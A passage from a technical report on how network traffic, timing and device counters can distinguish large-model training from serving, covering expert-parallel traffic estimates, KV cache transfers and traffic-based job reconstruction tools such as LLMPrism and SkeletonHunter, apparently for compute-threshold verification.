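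According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 61 layers, and all but the first three, or 58, have experts. The hidden dimension is 7,168, and the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) states that DeepSeek sends activations at one byte per value and returns results at two. Each token therefore generates 8 × 7,168 × 3 × 58 bytes of traffic, or just under 10 MB. The model also has one shared expert that processes every token. In the technical report's decode set-up, the shared expert sits on separate GPUs like any other expert, which raises the figure to 11.2 MB.

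If the load is even, each accelerator sends 3.3 MB for every token of its own and returns 6.7 MB of results for other accelerators' tokens. Multiplying the 10 MB total by a published decode rate gives an estimate of what one accelerator sends per second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts the average decode rate of DeepSeek's own service at 1,850 tokens per second per H800 GPU, and vLLM (2025) reports 2,200 per H200. LMSYS, a research organisation whose blog covers the SGLang serving software, reports 22,300 output tokens per second per node of eight H100s in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). Its *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) gives 7,583 per GPU for a newer system, in which fast links join 72 GPUs in one rack.

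| Deployment | Output tokens per second, per GPU | Estimated all-to-all traffic sent, per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, H800 | 1,850 | 18 GB/s |
| vLLM, H200 | 2,200 | 22 GB/s |
| LMSYS, H100 | 2,790 | 28 GB/s |
| LMSYS, GB200 NVL72 | 7,583 | 76 GB/s |

These estimates assume DeepSeek's number formats. The first row comes from a live service and the others from benchmarks, which keep the batches fuller than most services could. Even the lowest figure is about six times the 3 GB/s that data-parallel training of Llama 3.1 405B needed per GPU, so high volume between nodes does not prove that a cluster is training. The highest figure is more than a 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) network link can carry. The GB200 system can reach it because its internal links carry 900 GB/s in each direction. If the whole expert group fits inside the rack, an observer between racks sees none of this traffic.

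The messages are small. Analytics Vidhya reports that users of DeepSeek's service received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a GPU that produced 1,850 tokens per second had to work on about 88 requests at once. In each expert layer it sent 88 × 8 = 704 copies of activations. In a group of 144 GPUs, that is about five copies per partner, or 35 KB sent and 70 KB returned. With two all-to-alls in each of 58 expert layers and about 21 steps per second, each GPU took part in roughly 2,400 all-to-alls per second. The amounts sent to different partners vary from layer to layer because the router's choices depend on the text.

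Prefill sends less over the network per token than decode. DeepSeek's prefill groups occupy four nodes, and each token travels at most once to each node that holds some of its experts, where internal links pass it on to the right GPUs. The node also adds up its experts' results before returning them, using a method that the technical report describes for training and DeepSeek reuses for prefill. A token therefore goes to at most three other nodes, which caps its network traffic at 3.7 MB instead of 10 MB. Each GPU processed 4,026 prompt tokens per second, excluding cached ones, so it sent at most about 15 GB/s between nodes. In decode, according to the technical report, DeepSeek gives up this saving and sends each copy of a token directly over the network to reduce latency.

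### How large the expert groups are

The technical report described decode groups of 320 GPUs in 40 nodes. DeepSeek's later deployment, described in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, used decode groups of 144 GPUs in 18 nodes and kept prefill groups at 32 GPUs. LMSYS's H100 system used 96 GPUs in 12 nodes for prefill and decode together. Singhania and colleagues served a smaller mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-235B, on 16 GPUs, with tensor parallelism for the other layers.

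Operators can also shrink the groups by changing the design. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) describes a model whose attention and feed-forward layers run on separate machines, so activations pass between them in every layer. Its decode group has 32 GPUs. The paper compares this with DeepSeek's 320, but that exaggerates the difference because DeepSeek had already reduced its group to 144 with its older design.

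Hardware limits the choice too. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), which covers serving on the H20, warns that spreading prefill over several nodes can delay the first token beyond the service's promised limit. The H20 is a GPU with much less computing power than the H800 but more than twice the bandwidth inside the node. The H20 servers had four 400 Gb/s network cards, while the H800 servers had eight. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 accelerators with a network on which traffic loses less than 3 per cent of its bandwidth when it crosses between nodes. This extends the group of accelerators joined by fast links from eight to 384.

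A large service runs many such groups, which don't need to exchange activations with each other. An observer would see dense traffic among the 144 members of a group and almost none between groups, apart from KV cache transfers.

### Other collectives in an expert-parallel server

Each GPU in these groups usually keeps its own copy of the attention layers and handles its own requests, while the experts are split across the group. Engineers call this data parallelism too, although it involves no gradients. The requests are independent, but the GPUs have to stay synchronized because any token may need an expert on any GPU. According to vLLM, a GPU without requests runs dummy passes so that the others can complete their exchanges. The regular all-to-alls therefore continue when demand is low, but each carries less data.

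The vLLM software can also carry out the all-to-all as an all-gather followed by a reduce-scatter, the two collectives typical of sharded training. Before it splits a batch in two to overlap communication with computation, the GPUs run a tiny all-reduce to confirm jointly that the split is worthwhile.

Serving can also move parameters between accelerators, producing periodic weight transfers that are unrelated to training. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so DeepSeek duplicates the busiest ones and updates the selection periodically, for example every ten minutes. vLLM can also reassign experts and transfer their weights without restarting the model. One DeepSeek-V3 expert has about 44 million parameters in each layer, or 44 MB at one byte each. A GPU that replaces one expert in each of the 58 layers receives about 2.6 GB.

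### KV caches between prefill and decode

Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, while decode spends most of its time reading memory. When both run on the same accelerators, one long prompt can delay other users' answers, and in an expert-parallel group it delays every member. Operators of large services therefore often run prefill and decode on separate machines. After prefill, the prefill machine sends the prompt's KV cache to the decode machine, which generates the answer.

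For most models, the size of the cache follows from the architecture:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × values per head × bytes per value.

The factor of 2 covers keys and values. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and eight key-value heads with 128 values each, so at two bytes per value, each token adds 328 KB to the cache. An 8,192-token prompt produces a cache of 2.7 GB. Zhao and colleagues give the cache size per token for three other models, and the remaining columns below are calculated from those figures.

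| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 8,192 tokens | Time on one 400 Gb/s link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 0.58 GB | 12 ms |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 2.7 GB | 54 ms |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 4.2 GB | 85 ms |

With tensor parallelism over eight GPUs, each GPU can hold one of the eight key-value heads and send its eighth of the cache, so the 2.7 GB become eight parallel transfers of about 340 MB. DeepSeek-V3 has a much smaller cache because it compresses keys and values into one short vector, so the formula based on heads does not apply to it.

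A transfer of this size is as large as many gradient buckets, but it goes from a prefill machine to a decode machine, and no array of similar size comes back. Its size depends on the prompt's length, and its timing depends on when users send requests.

Prefill produces cache at a modest average rate. For a 70B model, it takes about 140 billion operations per token, so a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second processes about 2,900 tokens per second and produces 0.94 GB/s of cache. DeepSeek's prefill is faster, at 4,026 newly processed tokens per second per GPU, but its cache is compressed, so each GPU produces only 0.28 GB/s. Including tokens already found in the cache, each GPU handles 9,213 tokens per second, which comes to 0.65 GB/s if the prefill machine forwards their entries too. In both cases, the all-to-alls carry far more data.

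Caches also travel to and from storage. DeepSeek keeps them on disk, so a prompt that begins with the same text as an earlier one does not need a full prefill. On the day for which DeepSeek published figures, 342 billion tokens were cached. At 70 KB per token, that is 24 petabytes, or an average of about 280 GB/s across the whole service. DeepSeek's *open infra index*, a list of its published infrastructure software, gives a peak of more than 40 GiB/s per machine for cache lookups.

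CloudMatrix384 splits its traffic across three networks. The fastest can carry the exchanges for tensor and expert parallelism, a second transfers KV caches from prefill to decode, and a third connects to storage and users. A tap on only the second network would show large one-way transfers at irregular times and might miss every collective.

### Pipelines, model loading and text

Pipeline parallelism needs the least bandwidth of the ways to divide a dense model, meaning one without experts. Xu and colleagues counted two transfers per stage boundary in each pass and attribute them to keys and values. This is doubtful because the arrays they recorded for the 8B model have 4,096 elements per token, the model's hidden dimension, while its keys have only 1,024. Each stage also computes the keys and values for its own layers, so it has no reason to send them on. The second array is more likely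 a running sum of earlier layers' outputs that the software keeps separate.

For Llama 3.1 70B with eight requests, two 128 KB arrays cross each pipeline boundary per decode step, or about 8 MB/s at 30 steps per second. If the operator instead runs tensor parallelism over the same 16 GPUs in four nodes, a plain ring all-reduce sends about 1.2 GB/s out of each node, roughly 150 times as much. Prefill generates more traffic in either layout. With pipeline parallelism, an 8,192-token prompt sends 268 MB across each boundary.

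Model loading produces rare but large transfers. A replica of a 70B model at 16 bits must load 140 GB of parameters when it starts, recovers from a failure, or is added to increase capacity, which takes 3.5 seconds at 40 GB/s. The data normally come from storage and travel one way, so a flow log that identifies the storage machines makes loading easy to recognise. Copying parameters from one set of accelerators to another is harder to interpret, because reinforcement learning sends updated weights to its serving machines in much the same way.

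The text that users send and receive adds very little traffic. Software commonly stores a token as a four-byte number, so a GPU producing 1,850 tokens per second emits 7.4 KB/s of output, while it sends about 18 GB/s to the other GPUs in its expert group. At four bytes per token, DeepSeek's whole service averaged 7.8 MB/s of output and 28 MB/s of input on the day for which it published figures. Packet headers and formatting add a good deal when a service sends tokens one at a time, but even if they multiplied the output by a hundred, the whole service would send its users less than 0.8 GB/s.

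## Which features of timing, volume and topology still separate the two?

By default, training and serving differ in at least seven features of their traffic, but each difference has exceptions in ordinary practice. The table compares data-parallel training of a large dense model with serving such a model. The volumes are for traffic between nodes.

| Feature | Training by default | Serving by default | Ordinary cases that break the rule |
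|---|---|---|---|
| Average volume sent per accelerator | 1 to 3 GB/s | megabytes per second, or nothing if a replica fits in one node | expert-parallel serving sends 18 GB/s or more |
| Message size | tens to hundreds of megabytes | kilobytes to a few megabytes | a long prompt produces all-reduces of over 100 MB; fully sharded training sends many messages of a few kilobytes |
| Period and regularity | the same pattern every few seconds, for hours | a pass every few tens of milliseconds, at varying intervals | steady batch inference is as regular as training; overlap blurs the gradient bursts |
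| What the payload scales with | parameters | tokens | pipeline and expert traffic in training scale with tokens; servers that rebalance experts move parameters |
| Who exchanges with whom | accelerators that hold the same part of the model in different replicas | accelerators in the same replica | mixture-of-experts training also needs all-to-alls |
| Direction | every replica sends about as much as it receives | forward through the pipeline, and from prefill to decode | all-reduces and all-to-alls in serving go both ways |
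| Dependence on user demand | none | traffic follows the number of requests | offline batch inference has no users waiting |

### Volume and message size

Average volume inside a pod is a poor test. The estimated 18 GB/s per GPU in DeepSeek's decode groups is already far above the rate of data-parallel training, and operators have reasons to go higher. Zhao and colleagues calculate the fastest possible decoding for DeepSeek-V3 with 400 Gb/s network cards. Each GPU alternates between two small batches, computing on one while the other's activations travel over the network. In this ideal case the network is the only limit, and every card sends 50 GB/s continuously. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) estimates that expert parallelism over 64 accelerators needs 117 to 235 GB/s per accelerator during an exchange. This is not an average, but it shows what designers of serving hardware are aiming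 for.

Low volume doesn't rule out training either. Gradient accumulation lowers the average volume, and a small run may send nothing over the network. *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication in the Performance of Supercomputer* (2025), which models training traffic, assumes that data-parallel training of a model that fits on one accelerator stays entirely inside a node. This case hardly matters for a rule about large runs, because a node has few accelerators.

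Message size is somewhat more informative. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, describe the library Meta uses for both training and serving. They call data-parallel exchanges large and serving messages small to medium, with a few megabytes for an all-to-all between experts.

However, a few megabytes is enough to use a link efficiently. *Communicate the Change* (2026) reports that bandwidth, rather than start-up time, becomes the limit on sending tokens to experts at about 3.5 to 4 MiB per GPU. A model with DeepSeek-V3's hidden dimension reaches this threshold at 256 tokens per GPU. DeepSeek's own service, with about 88 requests per GPU, stayed below it. Speculative decoding, in which the model checks several guessed tokens in one pass, raises the number of tokens per GPU. *ISER-MoE* (2026) describes a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 2,626 requests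 in progress, 16 decode GPUs and three guessed tokens per request. If nearly all the requests were in decode, each GPU handled about 164 requests and more than 600 tokens per pass. At that load, an observer would probably no longer see the busy but lightly loaded links that are typical of decode.

Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their architectures converge. This has largely happened for volume and message size.

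### Rhythm and user demand

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, recorded what one GPU sent while training a 145-billion-parameter model. A step with m micro-batches produced 2m blocks of traffic, one for each forward and each backward pass, separated by pauses for computation. The blocks repeated with the same durations throughout training. An observer between nodes would see much less of this pattern, because tensor parallelism, which usually stays inside a node, produced over 99 per cent of the volume. Gradient exchanges cross between nodes, but Si and colleagues note that they often overlap well with other work, so they fill some of the pauses that would make the rhythm obvious.

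Serving runs a forward pass for each new token. How regular these passes are depends partly on whether prefill and decode share machines. When they do, long prompts delay decoding, so the interval between passes varies with what users send. When they run on separate machines, the interval depends only on the decode batch. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a service with separate machines that runs the language model GLM-5.2 on 24 GPUs, where tuning cut the time per output token from 40 to 17 milliseconds. A decode group with full batches can run passes at regular intervals, but these intervals are hundreds of times shorter than the six-second training step of Llama 3.1 405B.

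Batch inference can repeat its communication at longer, regular intervals. Suppose an operator uses a 70-billion-parameter model to classify an archive of documents, cut into pieces of 8,192 tokens. Each piece needs about 1.1 × 10^15 operations, so eight GPUs that sustain 400 trillion operations per second each would finish one every 0.36 seconds. Each piece would require the same all-reduces, with the same sizes, at any time of day. The traffic would have neither the irregular intervals nor the daily cycle of an interactive service.

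If load follows a daily cycle, that supports the claim that the machines are serving a model, but only for the hours in which they follow the cycle. DeepSeek's overview of its service, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, describes high load by day and low load at night, when DeepSeek moves some of the nodes to research and training. The same machines may therefore serve and train within 24 hours, so a verifier would have to classify periods of time as well as machines.

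Batch inference still lacks a backward pass. In mixture-of-experts models, the backward pass produces a distinctive pattern. Li and colleagues describe it using a traffic matrix, a table of how much each accelerator sends to every other. Training runs four all-to-alls per expert layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, while serving runs only the forward two. The second forward all-to-all returns the results of the first, so its matrix is the same with senders and receivers swapped. The backward pass repeats both matrices because the gradients must return to the experts that processed the tokens. An observer who could measure the traffic between every pair of accelerators in each exchange could look for matrices that recur in reverse order, from the last layer to the first.

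This test would not require knowing where one replica ends, but it has weaknesses. Li and colleagues found that the matrices become more uniform as training progresses, because the router learns to spread tokens evenly. Nearly uniform matrices are hard to match with each other. Some software also pads messages to a fixed size, which would make the matrices identical. Si and colleagues describe this padding as an inefficient workaround. Li and colleagues checked the pattern in one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and studied only training, so it is unclear how well the test would work on a real cluster.

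### Which accelerators exchange data

Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023) wanted to build a cheaper network with only the connections training needs. In *Rail-only*, they calculated the traffic from training models of 146 billion to 1 trillion parameters on up to 3,072 GPUs, in servers of eight. Over 99 per cent of GPU pairs exchanged nothing, because a GPU in a ring sends to only one other. Even a GPU that belongs to several rings and a pipeline has only a handful of partners. For the largest model, GPUs in the same server exchanged about 300 GB, and those in different servers about 6 GB.

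All traffic between servers stayed within rails. A rail is the set of GPUs in the same position in each server, such as every server's third GPU. With tensor parallelism inside each server, these GPUs hold corresponding slices of the layers, so they are the ones that need to combine gradients or pass on activations. Wang and colleagues proposed removing the switches that connect different rails, which would cut the network's cost by 38 to 77 per cent.

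This sparse pattern comes from the layout, so serving can produce it as well as training. If an operator serves the same model with tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between servers, the pipeline stages again send their activations along the rails, and nearly all pairs of GPUs exchange nothing. Wang and colleagues left serving to future work, but suggested that each group of GPUs with fast links could serve on its own, with the rails used to balance the load.

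Mixture-of-experts models produce a different pattern, all-to-all traffic, in both training and serving, so finding it tells an observer something about the model but not whether it is being trained. Wang and colleagues calculated that all-to-all exchanges made up 27 per cent of the traffic when training a model with 128 experts on 128 GPUs. They assumed that the router spreads tokens evenly, so every GPU exchanges data with every other.

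Software can hide even this difference from an observer between the servers. A GPU can use the fast links inside its server to pass data to a GPU on the destination's rail, which then sends it over the network. In the example with 128 GPUs, each GPU would then have 15 network partners instead of 120. Wang and colleagues calculate that forwarding makes the all-to-all only 4.1 to 5.6 per cent slower, and Nvidia's NCCL library already supports this forwarding.

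The direction of pipeline traffic is more useful. In the matrices Li and colleagues measured, training traffic runs both ways between neighbouring stages, whereas Xu and colleagues describe only forward transfers in serving. If almost no traffic returns from one stage to the stage before it, the operator can't be running ordinary training across the two. Two-way traffic is weaker evidence of training, because a serving system may run all-reduces or all-to-alls between the same machines.

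### What replicas need from each other

The best remaining evidence is the traffic between replicas. Training replicas work on different data, so they must keep combining their gradients to stay copies of one model. This exchange runs in both directions and grows with the number of trained parameters.

Serving replicas have no gradients to exchange, and any of them can answer a request alone. AWS Neuron's *Data Parallelism (DP)*, part of the documentation for Amazon's accelerators, states that replicas without shared experts "never wait for each other". They can also process batches of different sizes. vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment* also describes the replicas of dense models as fully independent, and recommends starting them as separate servers.

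This difference remains after changes that weaken the other features. Sharding, bucketing, overlap and the choice of ring or tree alter the size or timing of messages, but the replicas still have to combine their gradients. An operator can substantially reduce the total traffic only by compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often, and either can affect how well the model learns.

Expert rebalancing is the closest ordinary serving comes to this kind of exchange, because accelerators can both send and receive parameters. But vLLM's *Expert Parallel Deployment* describes it as periodic. If each DeepSeek GPU replaces one expert per layer every ten minutes, it receives about 4 MB/s on average, several hundred times less than the 3 GB/s of data-parallel training. The system in *ISER-MoE* copies busy experts into spare slots during serving and may do so much more often, but these copies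 stay within one serving group and are not summed.

Training with a single replica avoids this test because there are no gradients from other replicas to combine. Scher and Thiergart consider an operator who claims to be serving from 128 pods but is training one very deep model across all of them with pipeline parallelism. The pods then exchange activations and gradients, and the volume of both scales with the number of tokens. Some scientific codes also run periodic all-reduces, so they could be mistaken for training.

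### Where one replica ends

The argument requires a verifier to know which accelerators make up a replica. This is easy for a dense model that fits in one node. But in a DeepSeek decode group, each of the 144 GPUs holds all of the attention layers and, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, the shared expert and two of the other experts. In vLLM's terms, each GPU is a separate data-parallel rank, but only the whole group holds a complete model and can work independently. A verifier who took each GPU for a replica would see 144 replicas in constant two-way exchange and might conclude that they were training.

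The addresses that receive user requests aren't enough to tell training from serving. vLLM lets operators give each rank its own address and use an external router to distribute requests. The ranks then look like separate servers from outside, although they still synchronise in every expert layer.

A verifier can also make the opposite mistake and take a training group for a single serving replica. In Wang and colleagues' example, the 128 GPUs hold different experts but identical copies of the other layers, which they train with data parallelism. The all-to-alls and the gradient exchanges therefore connect the same GPUs. A verifier who treated them all as one replica would find no exchange between replicas, even though the group was training. The mistake matters more for larger groups. At 400 trillion operations per second each, 128 GPUs would need more than six years to reach the EU's threshold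 of 10^25 operations, but several thousand newer accelerators could reach it within weeks.

Separate prefill and decode pools are difficult to tell from data-parallel training because each pool holds a full copy of the model and the two exchange a lot of data. For the models considered earlier, transferring the KV caches takes between 0.3 and 0.9 GB/s per prefill GPU. Long conversations could push this higher. In the *ISER-MoE* test, which replayed the work of coding agents, the system already had about 95 per cent of the KV cache entries it needed. If DeepSeek-V3's prefill GPUs had the same share of cached tokens and each still computed 4,026 new ones per second, each would handle about 80,000 tokens per second in total. At 70 KB per token, forwarding the whole cache would take 5.6 GB/s, more than data-parallel training of Llama 3.1 405B. A service that forwards only the parts missing from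 the decode machine would send far less.

Volume alone would not distinguish KV caches from gradients. To tell them apart by direction and regularity, a verifier needs traffic records that cover both directions and show individual steps.

Latency also helps to limit how far a serving replica can spread. In Meta's cluster, according to Si and colleagues, latency is 7 times as high between racks as within a rack, 15 times as high between zones of a data centre, and 30 times as high between buildings. If a message took 5 microseconds within a rack, it would take 150 between buildings. DeepSeek-V3 needs 116 all-to-alls per token, so spreading a replica over two buildings could add about 17 milliseconds to each token, as much as the whole time per token in the GLM-5.2 service. Overlapping communication with computation might hide part of the delay, but an operator whose users need fast responses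 still has good reason to keep each replica close together.

Training tolerates distance between GPUs better than serving does. Si and colleagues place data-parallel exchanges at the outermost level of a large job, where they can cross between buildings. Heavy, regular, two-way traffic at that level is much better evidence of training than the same traffic inside a rack. However, an observer there sees only part of the exchange. Wang and colleagues calculated a layout of 4,096 GPUs in 16 pods, in which each set of 64 GPUs that combined gradients spanned two pods. Links inside the pods carried 98 per cent of the all-reduce traffic, and the network between pods carried the other 2 per cent.

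On a shared cluster, the verifier also has to work out which flows belong to the same job. Zabreyko and colleagues found that almost half of the jobs in a report from Alibaba were spread across several racks, where their traffic mixes with traffic from other jobs.

One solution is for the operator to declare which accelerators form each replica. Li and colleagues show that a dense model's layout determines which accelerators exchange data, so a verifier could compare the observed traffic matrix with the declared layout. The verifier could then check that the declared replicas don't regularly exchange gradient-sized amounts of data with each other.

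Alternatively, the verifier could impose the boundaries. Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of about 128 GPUs, large enough to serve a model efficiently but not much larger, with very little bandwidth between them. DeepSeek's 144-GPU decode group would not fit in such a pod, so its operator would have to shrink the group or send the all-to-alls across the restricted links.

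## How accurately has training been recognised from traffic and counters?

To compare an operator's declared replicas with the real ones, a verifier needs to measure which devices exchange data with each other, how much and when. Cloud companies already collect much of this information to find faults in their networks, and some can use it to reconstruct the layout of a training job almost perfectly. But they developed and tested these methods on clusters that only train. The largest direct test of distinguishing training from inference used single servers and relied mostly on signals other than traffic.

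### What each measuring point records

The switches between nodes are the natural place to observe traffic between replicas. In port mirroring, a switch copies the packets that pass through one of its ports and sends them to another machine. *Application identification in data centres* (Popeanga, 2025), a Cambridge dissertation, also describes optical taps, passive devices that divert part of the light in a fibre. Neither method disturbs the workload, whereas recording packets on the servers can slow it down.

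Keeping every packet of a large run is impractical. The data-parallel traffic of Meta's 16,384 GPUs came to about 49 TB/s, at 3 GB/s per GPU. Monitoring systems therefore keep only parts of the packets or summarise them in flow records. Two GPUs may keep a connection open for days, so the software needs a rule for where a flow ends. If it closes a record only after 100 milliseconds without a packet, decode passes 50 milliseconds apart merge into one long flow.

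Network cards count the bytes they send and receive but do not usually break the total down by the machine at the other end. Nvidia's basic interface for reading GPU counters, NVML, reports traffic on the PCIe link, which connects the GPU to the rest of the server and usually to the network card. A more detailed interface, DCGM, also reports NVLink traffic.

The communication library that runs the collectives can supply finer detail. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes a library that tracks individual transfer requests and measures each network card's bandwidth at microsecond scale. The library averages over a sliding window because estimates from single messages were unstable when other traffic shared the link. The operator controls this software, so a verifier could rely on it only with proof that nobody had altered it.

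| Measuring point | Shows partners? | Includes traffic inside a node? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch or optical tap | yes | no |
| Network-card counters | no | no |
| GPU counters, NVML | no | PCIe only |
| GPU counters, DCGM | no | PCIe and NVLink |
| Communication library | yes | can include it |

Encryption hides the content of packets but leaves their timing and volume visible. Popeanga reviews ways of classifying network traffic. Identifying applications by port number gave no more than 70 per cent accuracy in a 2005 study. Inspecting the content worked better until encryption became normal. Classifiers that use statistics such as packet lengths do not need the content and have reached up to 99 per cent accuracy. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) finds that timing patterns remain visible in encrypted replies from ten language models to the same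 prompt. That traffic runs between a service and its users, so the result doesn't show what an observer could learn from traffic between accelerators.

### How often to take a reading

The regular cycle of training shows up only if the interval between readings is less than half the length of the cycle, so a six-second training step needs readings less than three seconds apart. Suppose a GPU sends 4.5 GB/s of gradients for four seconds and then nothing for two. Readings every second show this pattern clearly. If the readings are exactly three seconds apart, each may happen to cover two seconds of traffic and one of silence, so they all show the same average of 3 GB/s and the cycle can't be seen.

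In this example, 15-second averages cover two and a half cycles and would stay between 2.7 and 3.3 GB/s, which is nearly flat. One-minute averages would be completely flat. Long averages can also create a false cycle. If the GPU sent all 18 GB of each step in one short burst, the 15-second intervals would alternately contain two and three bursts, and the job would seem to have a 30-second cycle.

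One reading per second preserves the period of a large training run's traffic but not the height of its bursts. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows the throughput of four network cards in a training job at Alibaba Cloud, with peaks of up to 15 Gb/s. According to the paper, the true peaks were close to the cards' full speed, but the monitoring produces only one average per second. The cards in the cluster run at 200 or 400 Gb/s. A 200 Gb/s card could send the data behind a 15 Gb/s reading in 75 milliseconds and stay idle for the rest of the second.

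Decode cycles are too short for any of these counters to resolve. A service that runs a pass every 17 milliseconds would need readings less than 8.5 milliseconds apart. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a GPU cluster, used DCGM at its maximum of ten readings per second and warns that this may still smooth out short bursts of communication. At that rate, a regular decode service looks like a constant load. A flat line in such data might therefore come from serving or from training that overlaps its communication well with computation.

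### Rebuilding a training job from flow records

In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) show how much an observer can learn about a training job from flow records alone. Several of them work for Huawei Cloud, which rents GPUs to tenants who don't disclose their models, layouts or even how many jobs they run. If a job slows down, the provider has to find the cause without this information. The flow records come from the switches and also give each flow's path.

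LLMPrism first works out which GPUs belong to the same job. It starts with each GPU in its own group, then merges the sender's and receiver's groups for every flow in one minute of traffic. For example, a job might run on 1,024 GPUs in 128 nodes, with tensor parallelism inside each node and pipeline and data parallelism between nodes. The traffic between nodes stays within rails, so the merging produces eight groups of 128 GPUs. The tensor-parallel traffic that links these groups never reaches a switch, so LLMPrism uses the provider's hardware map to combine groups that occupy exactly the same servers.

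LLMPrism next finds where one training step ends and another begins. For each pair of GPUs, it lists the intervals between successive flows, which are short within a step and much longer between steps. It detects these breaks with Bayesian online change-point detection, which tracks how long the current run of similar intervals has lasted. After each new interval, the method calculates the probability that the run has just ended and marks a boundary if that probability exceeds 0.95.

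This method does not require the step length to be known in advance or to stay the same. Real training is less regular than the theory suggests. *Holmes* (Yao, Hu and colleagues) measured training on tens of thousands of GPUs and found that some steps took more than twice the usual time.

LLMPrism then classifies each pair's traffic as pipeline or data-parallel by counting the different flow sizes within a step. A pipeline stage sends an array of the same size for every micro-batch, so all flows between two neighbouring stages should be the same size. Data-parallel exchanges are larger and are usually split into flows of various sizes. LLMPrism labels a pair pipeline if it has only one flow size in most steps, and data-parallel otherwise.

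Lost packets and incomplete records cause some data-parallel pairs to be labelled as pipeline pairs, but Jiang and colleagues found no errors in the other direction. If GPU A combines gradients with B, and B does so with C, then all three must belong to the same data-parallel group. Jiang and colleagues therefore correct the errors by giving every pair in such a group the data-parallel label.

LLMPrism runs change-point detection again, only on data-parallel flows, to rebuild the timeline of each GPU. The last of these flows in each cluster marks the end of a training step. LLMPrism counts the gaps between exchanges as computation. The provider can then see which step or group of GPUs is slower than the others.

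### What LLMPrism's accuracy figures cover

Huawei has used LLMPrism since October 2024 on a platform with hundreds of internal users and partner companies. Jiang and colleagues could not evaluate it on a large scale because of tenants' privacy, so they tested each stage on jobs run by Huawei's own teams.

| Stage | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping GPUs into jobs | one minute of flows from a training cluster with 2,880 GPUs | 19 jobs found and confirmed by hand |
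| Labelling pairs as pipeline or data-parallel | five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each | 100% of pairs correct with one minute of flows |
| Rebuilding the timeline | one job with 1,024 GPUs, compared with the training software's own records | error within 0.3% |

The method has no access to the servers. Without the correction for data-parallel groups, its labelling was 96 per cent accurate with one minute of flows and 99.6 per cent accurate with ten minutes. If the 0.3 per cent refers to the length of a step, it is about 19 milliseconds in a 6.2-second step.

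The paper's introduction claims 100 per cent accuracy in identifying both training jobs and their parallelism. The evidence for identifying jobs is the single test on 2,880 GPUs, which got all 19 jobs right. That is a small sample, and a method that got one job in seven wrong would still get 19 right in a row about one time in twenty.

The more serious limitation for a verifier is that none of the tests included serving. The grouping stage treats any GPUs that exchange flows as a training job. This is reasonable on a training platform, but it means a program unable to recognise training could also have scored 19 out of 19. The tests show that LLMPrism can separate training jobs from each other and work out their layout, but not how often it would mistake a serving system for training.

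LLMPrism's rules suggest that it would often mistake serving for training. In one of DeepSeek's decode groups, the all-to-alls connect 144 GPUs, which LLMPrism would report as one training job. This traffic is uneven, so many GPU pairs would have several flow sizes and get the data-parallel label. Pairs that exchange KV caches of different sizes would probably get the same label. These transfers would also lead LLMPrism to merge the prefill and decode groups into a single job.

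The reconstructed timeline might still help a verifier tell training from serving, if the flow records are fine enough to separate one pass from the next. At about 21 passes per second, a decode group has a cycle of roughly 48 milliseconds, while a large training run takes seconds per step. Batch inference on long documents would be harder to tell from training a small model, because a cycle of either can last a sizeable fraction of a second.

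### Inferring the layout from network-card totals

SkeletonHunter recovers a similar layout without a record of which devices exchange data. Liu and colleagues built it to find network failures in Alibaba Cloud's training service, which has more than 40,000 GPUs. Testing every connection in a job with 2,048 network cards would take about 34 minutes, so they wanted to test only the connections that a job uses, but customers do not reveal these.

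Their solution uses the throughput of each network card, measured once a second. Cards in the same position in different replicas carry the same kind of traffic at the same time, so their throughput rises and falls together. The software uses a short-time Fourier transform to calculate how strong each frequency is in a card's throughput and how this changes over time, then groups cards with similar results. Three constraints make the grouping more reliable. The groups should be as equal in size as possible, no group may contain two cards from the same server, and the average group size, rounded to a whole number, must divide the total number of cards exactly.

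The size of each group gives the number of replicas. If a job has 512 GPUs, each with its own network card, and the software finds 64 groups of eight cards, the job has eight replicas of 64 GPUs each. Small delays between groups reveal the order of the pipeline stages, because the same burst occurs earlier in the first stage than in the second. In Liu and colleagues' example of such a job, each card has 64 candidate partners on its rail but needs to reach only nine, which would be its seven counterparts in the other replicas and its two neighbours in the pipeline. With the inferred layout, a round of tests on 2,048 cards took 25 seconds instead of 34 minutes.

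Over six months, SkeletonHunter found 4,816 network failures. Of its alarms, 98.2 per cent were correct (precision), and it found 99.3 per cent of real failures (recall). These figures measure how well it detects broken connections, not how well it recognises training. The software starts with the information that every job is meant to be training, and with a record of which GPUs the customer has rented for it. Liu and colleagues warn that the inferred layout may be wrong if customers are only debugging software or use new forms of parallelism.

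A verifier could still borrow the idea of looking for synchronised bursts. Gradient exchanges keep the cycles of training replicas aligned throughout the job. Independent serving replicas would gradually fall out of step because of small differences in speed, even if they started the same batch inference together. The GPUs of an expert-parallel group do stay synchronised, but their cycles are too short to show up in one-second readings. Network-card totals might therefore reveal training replicas on a cluster that also serves models, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

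### Training a classifier on examples

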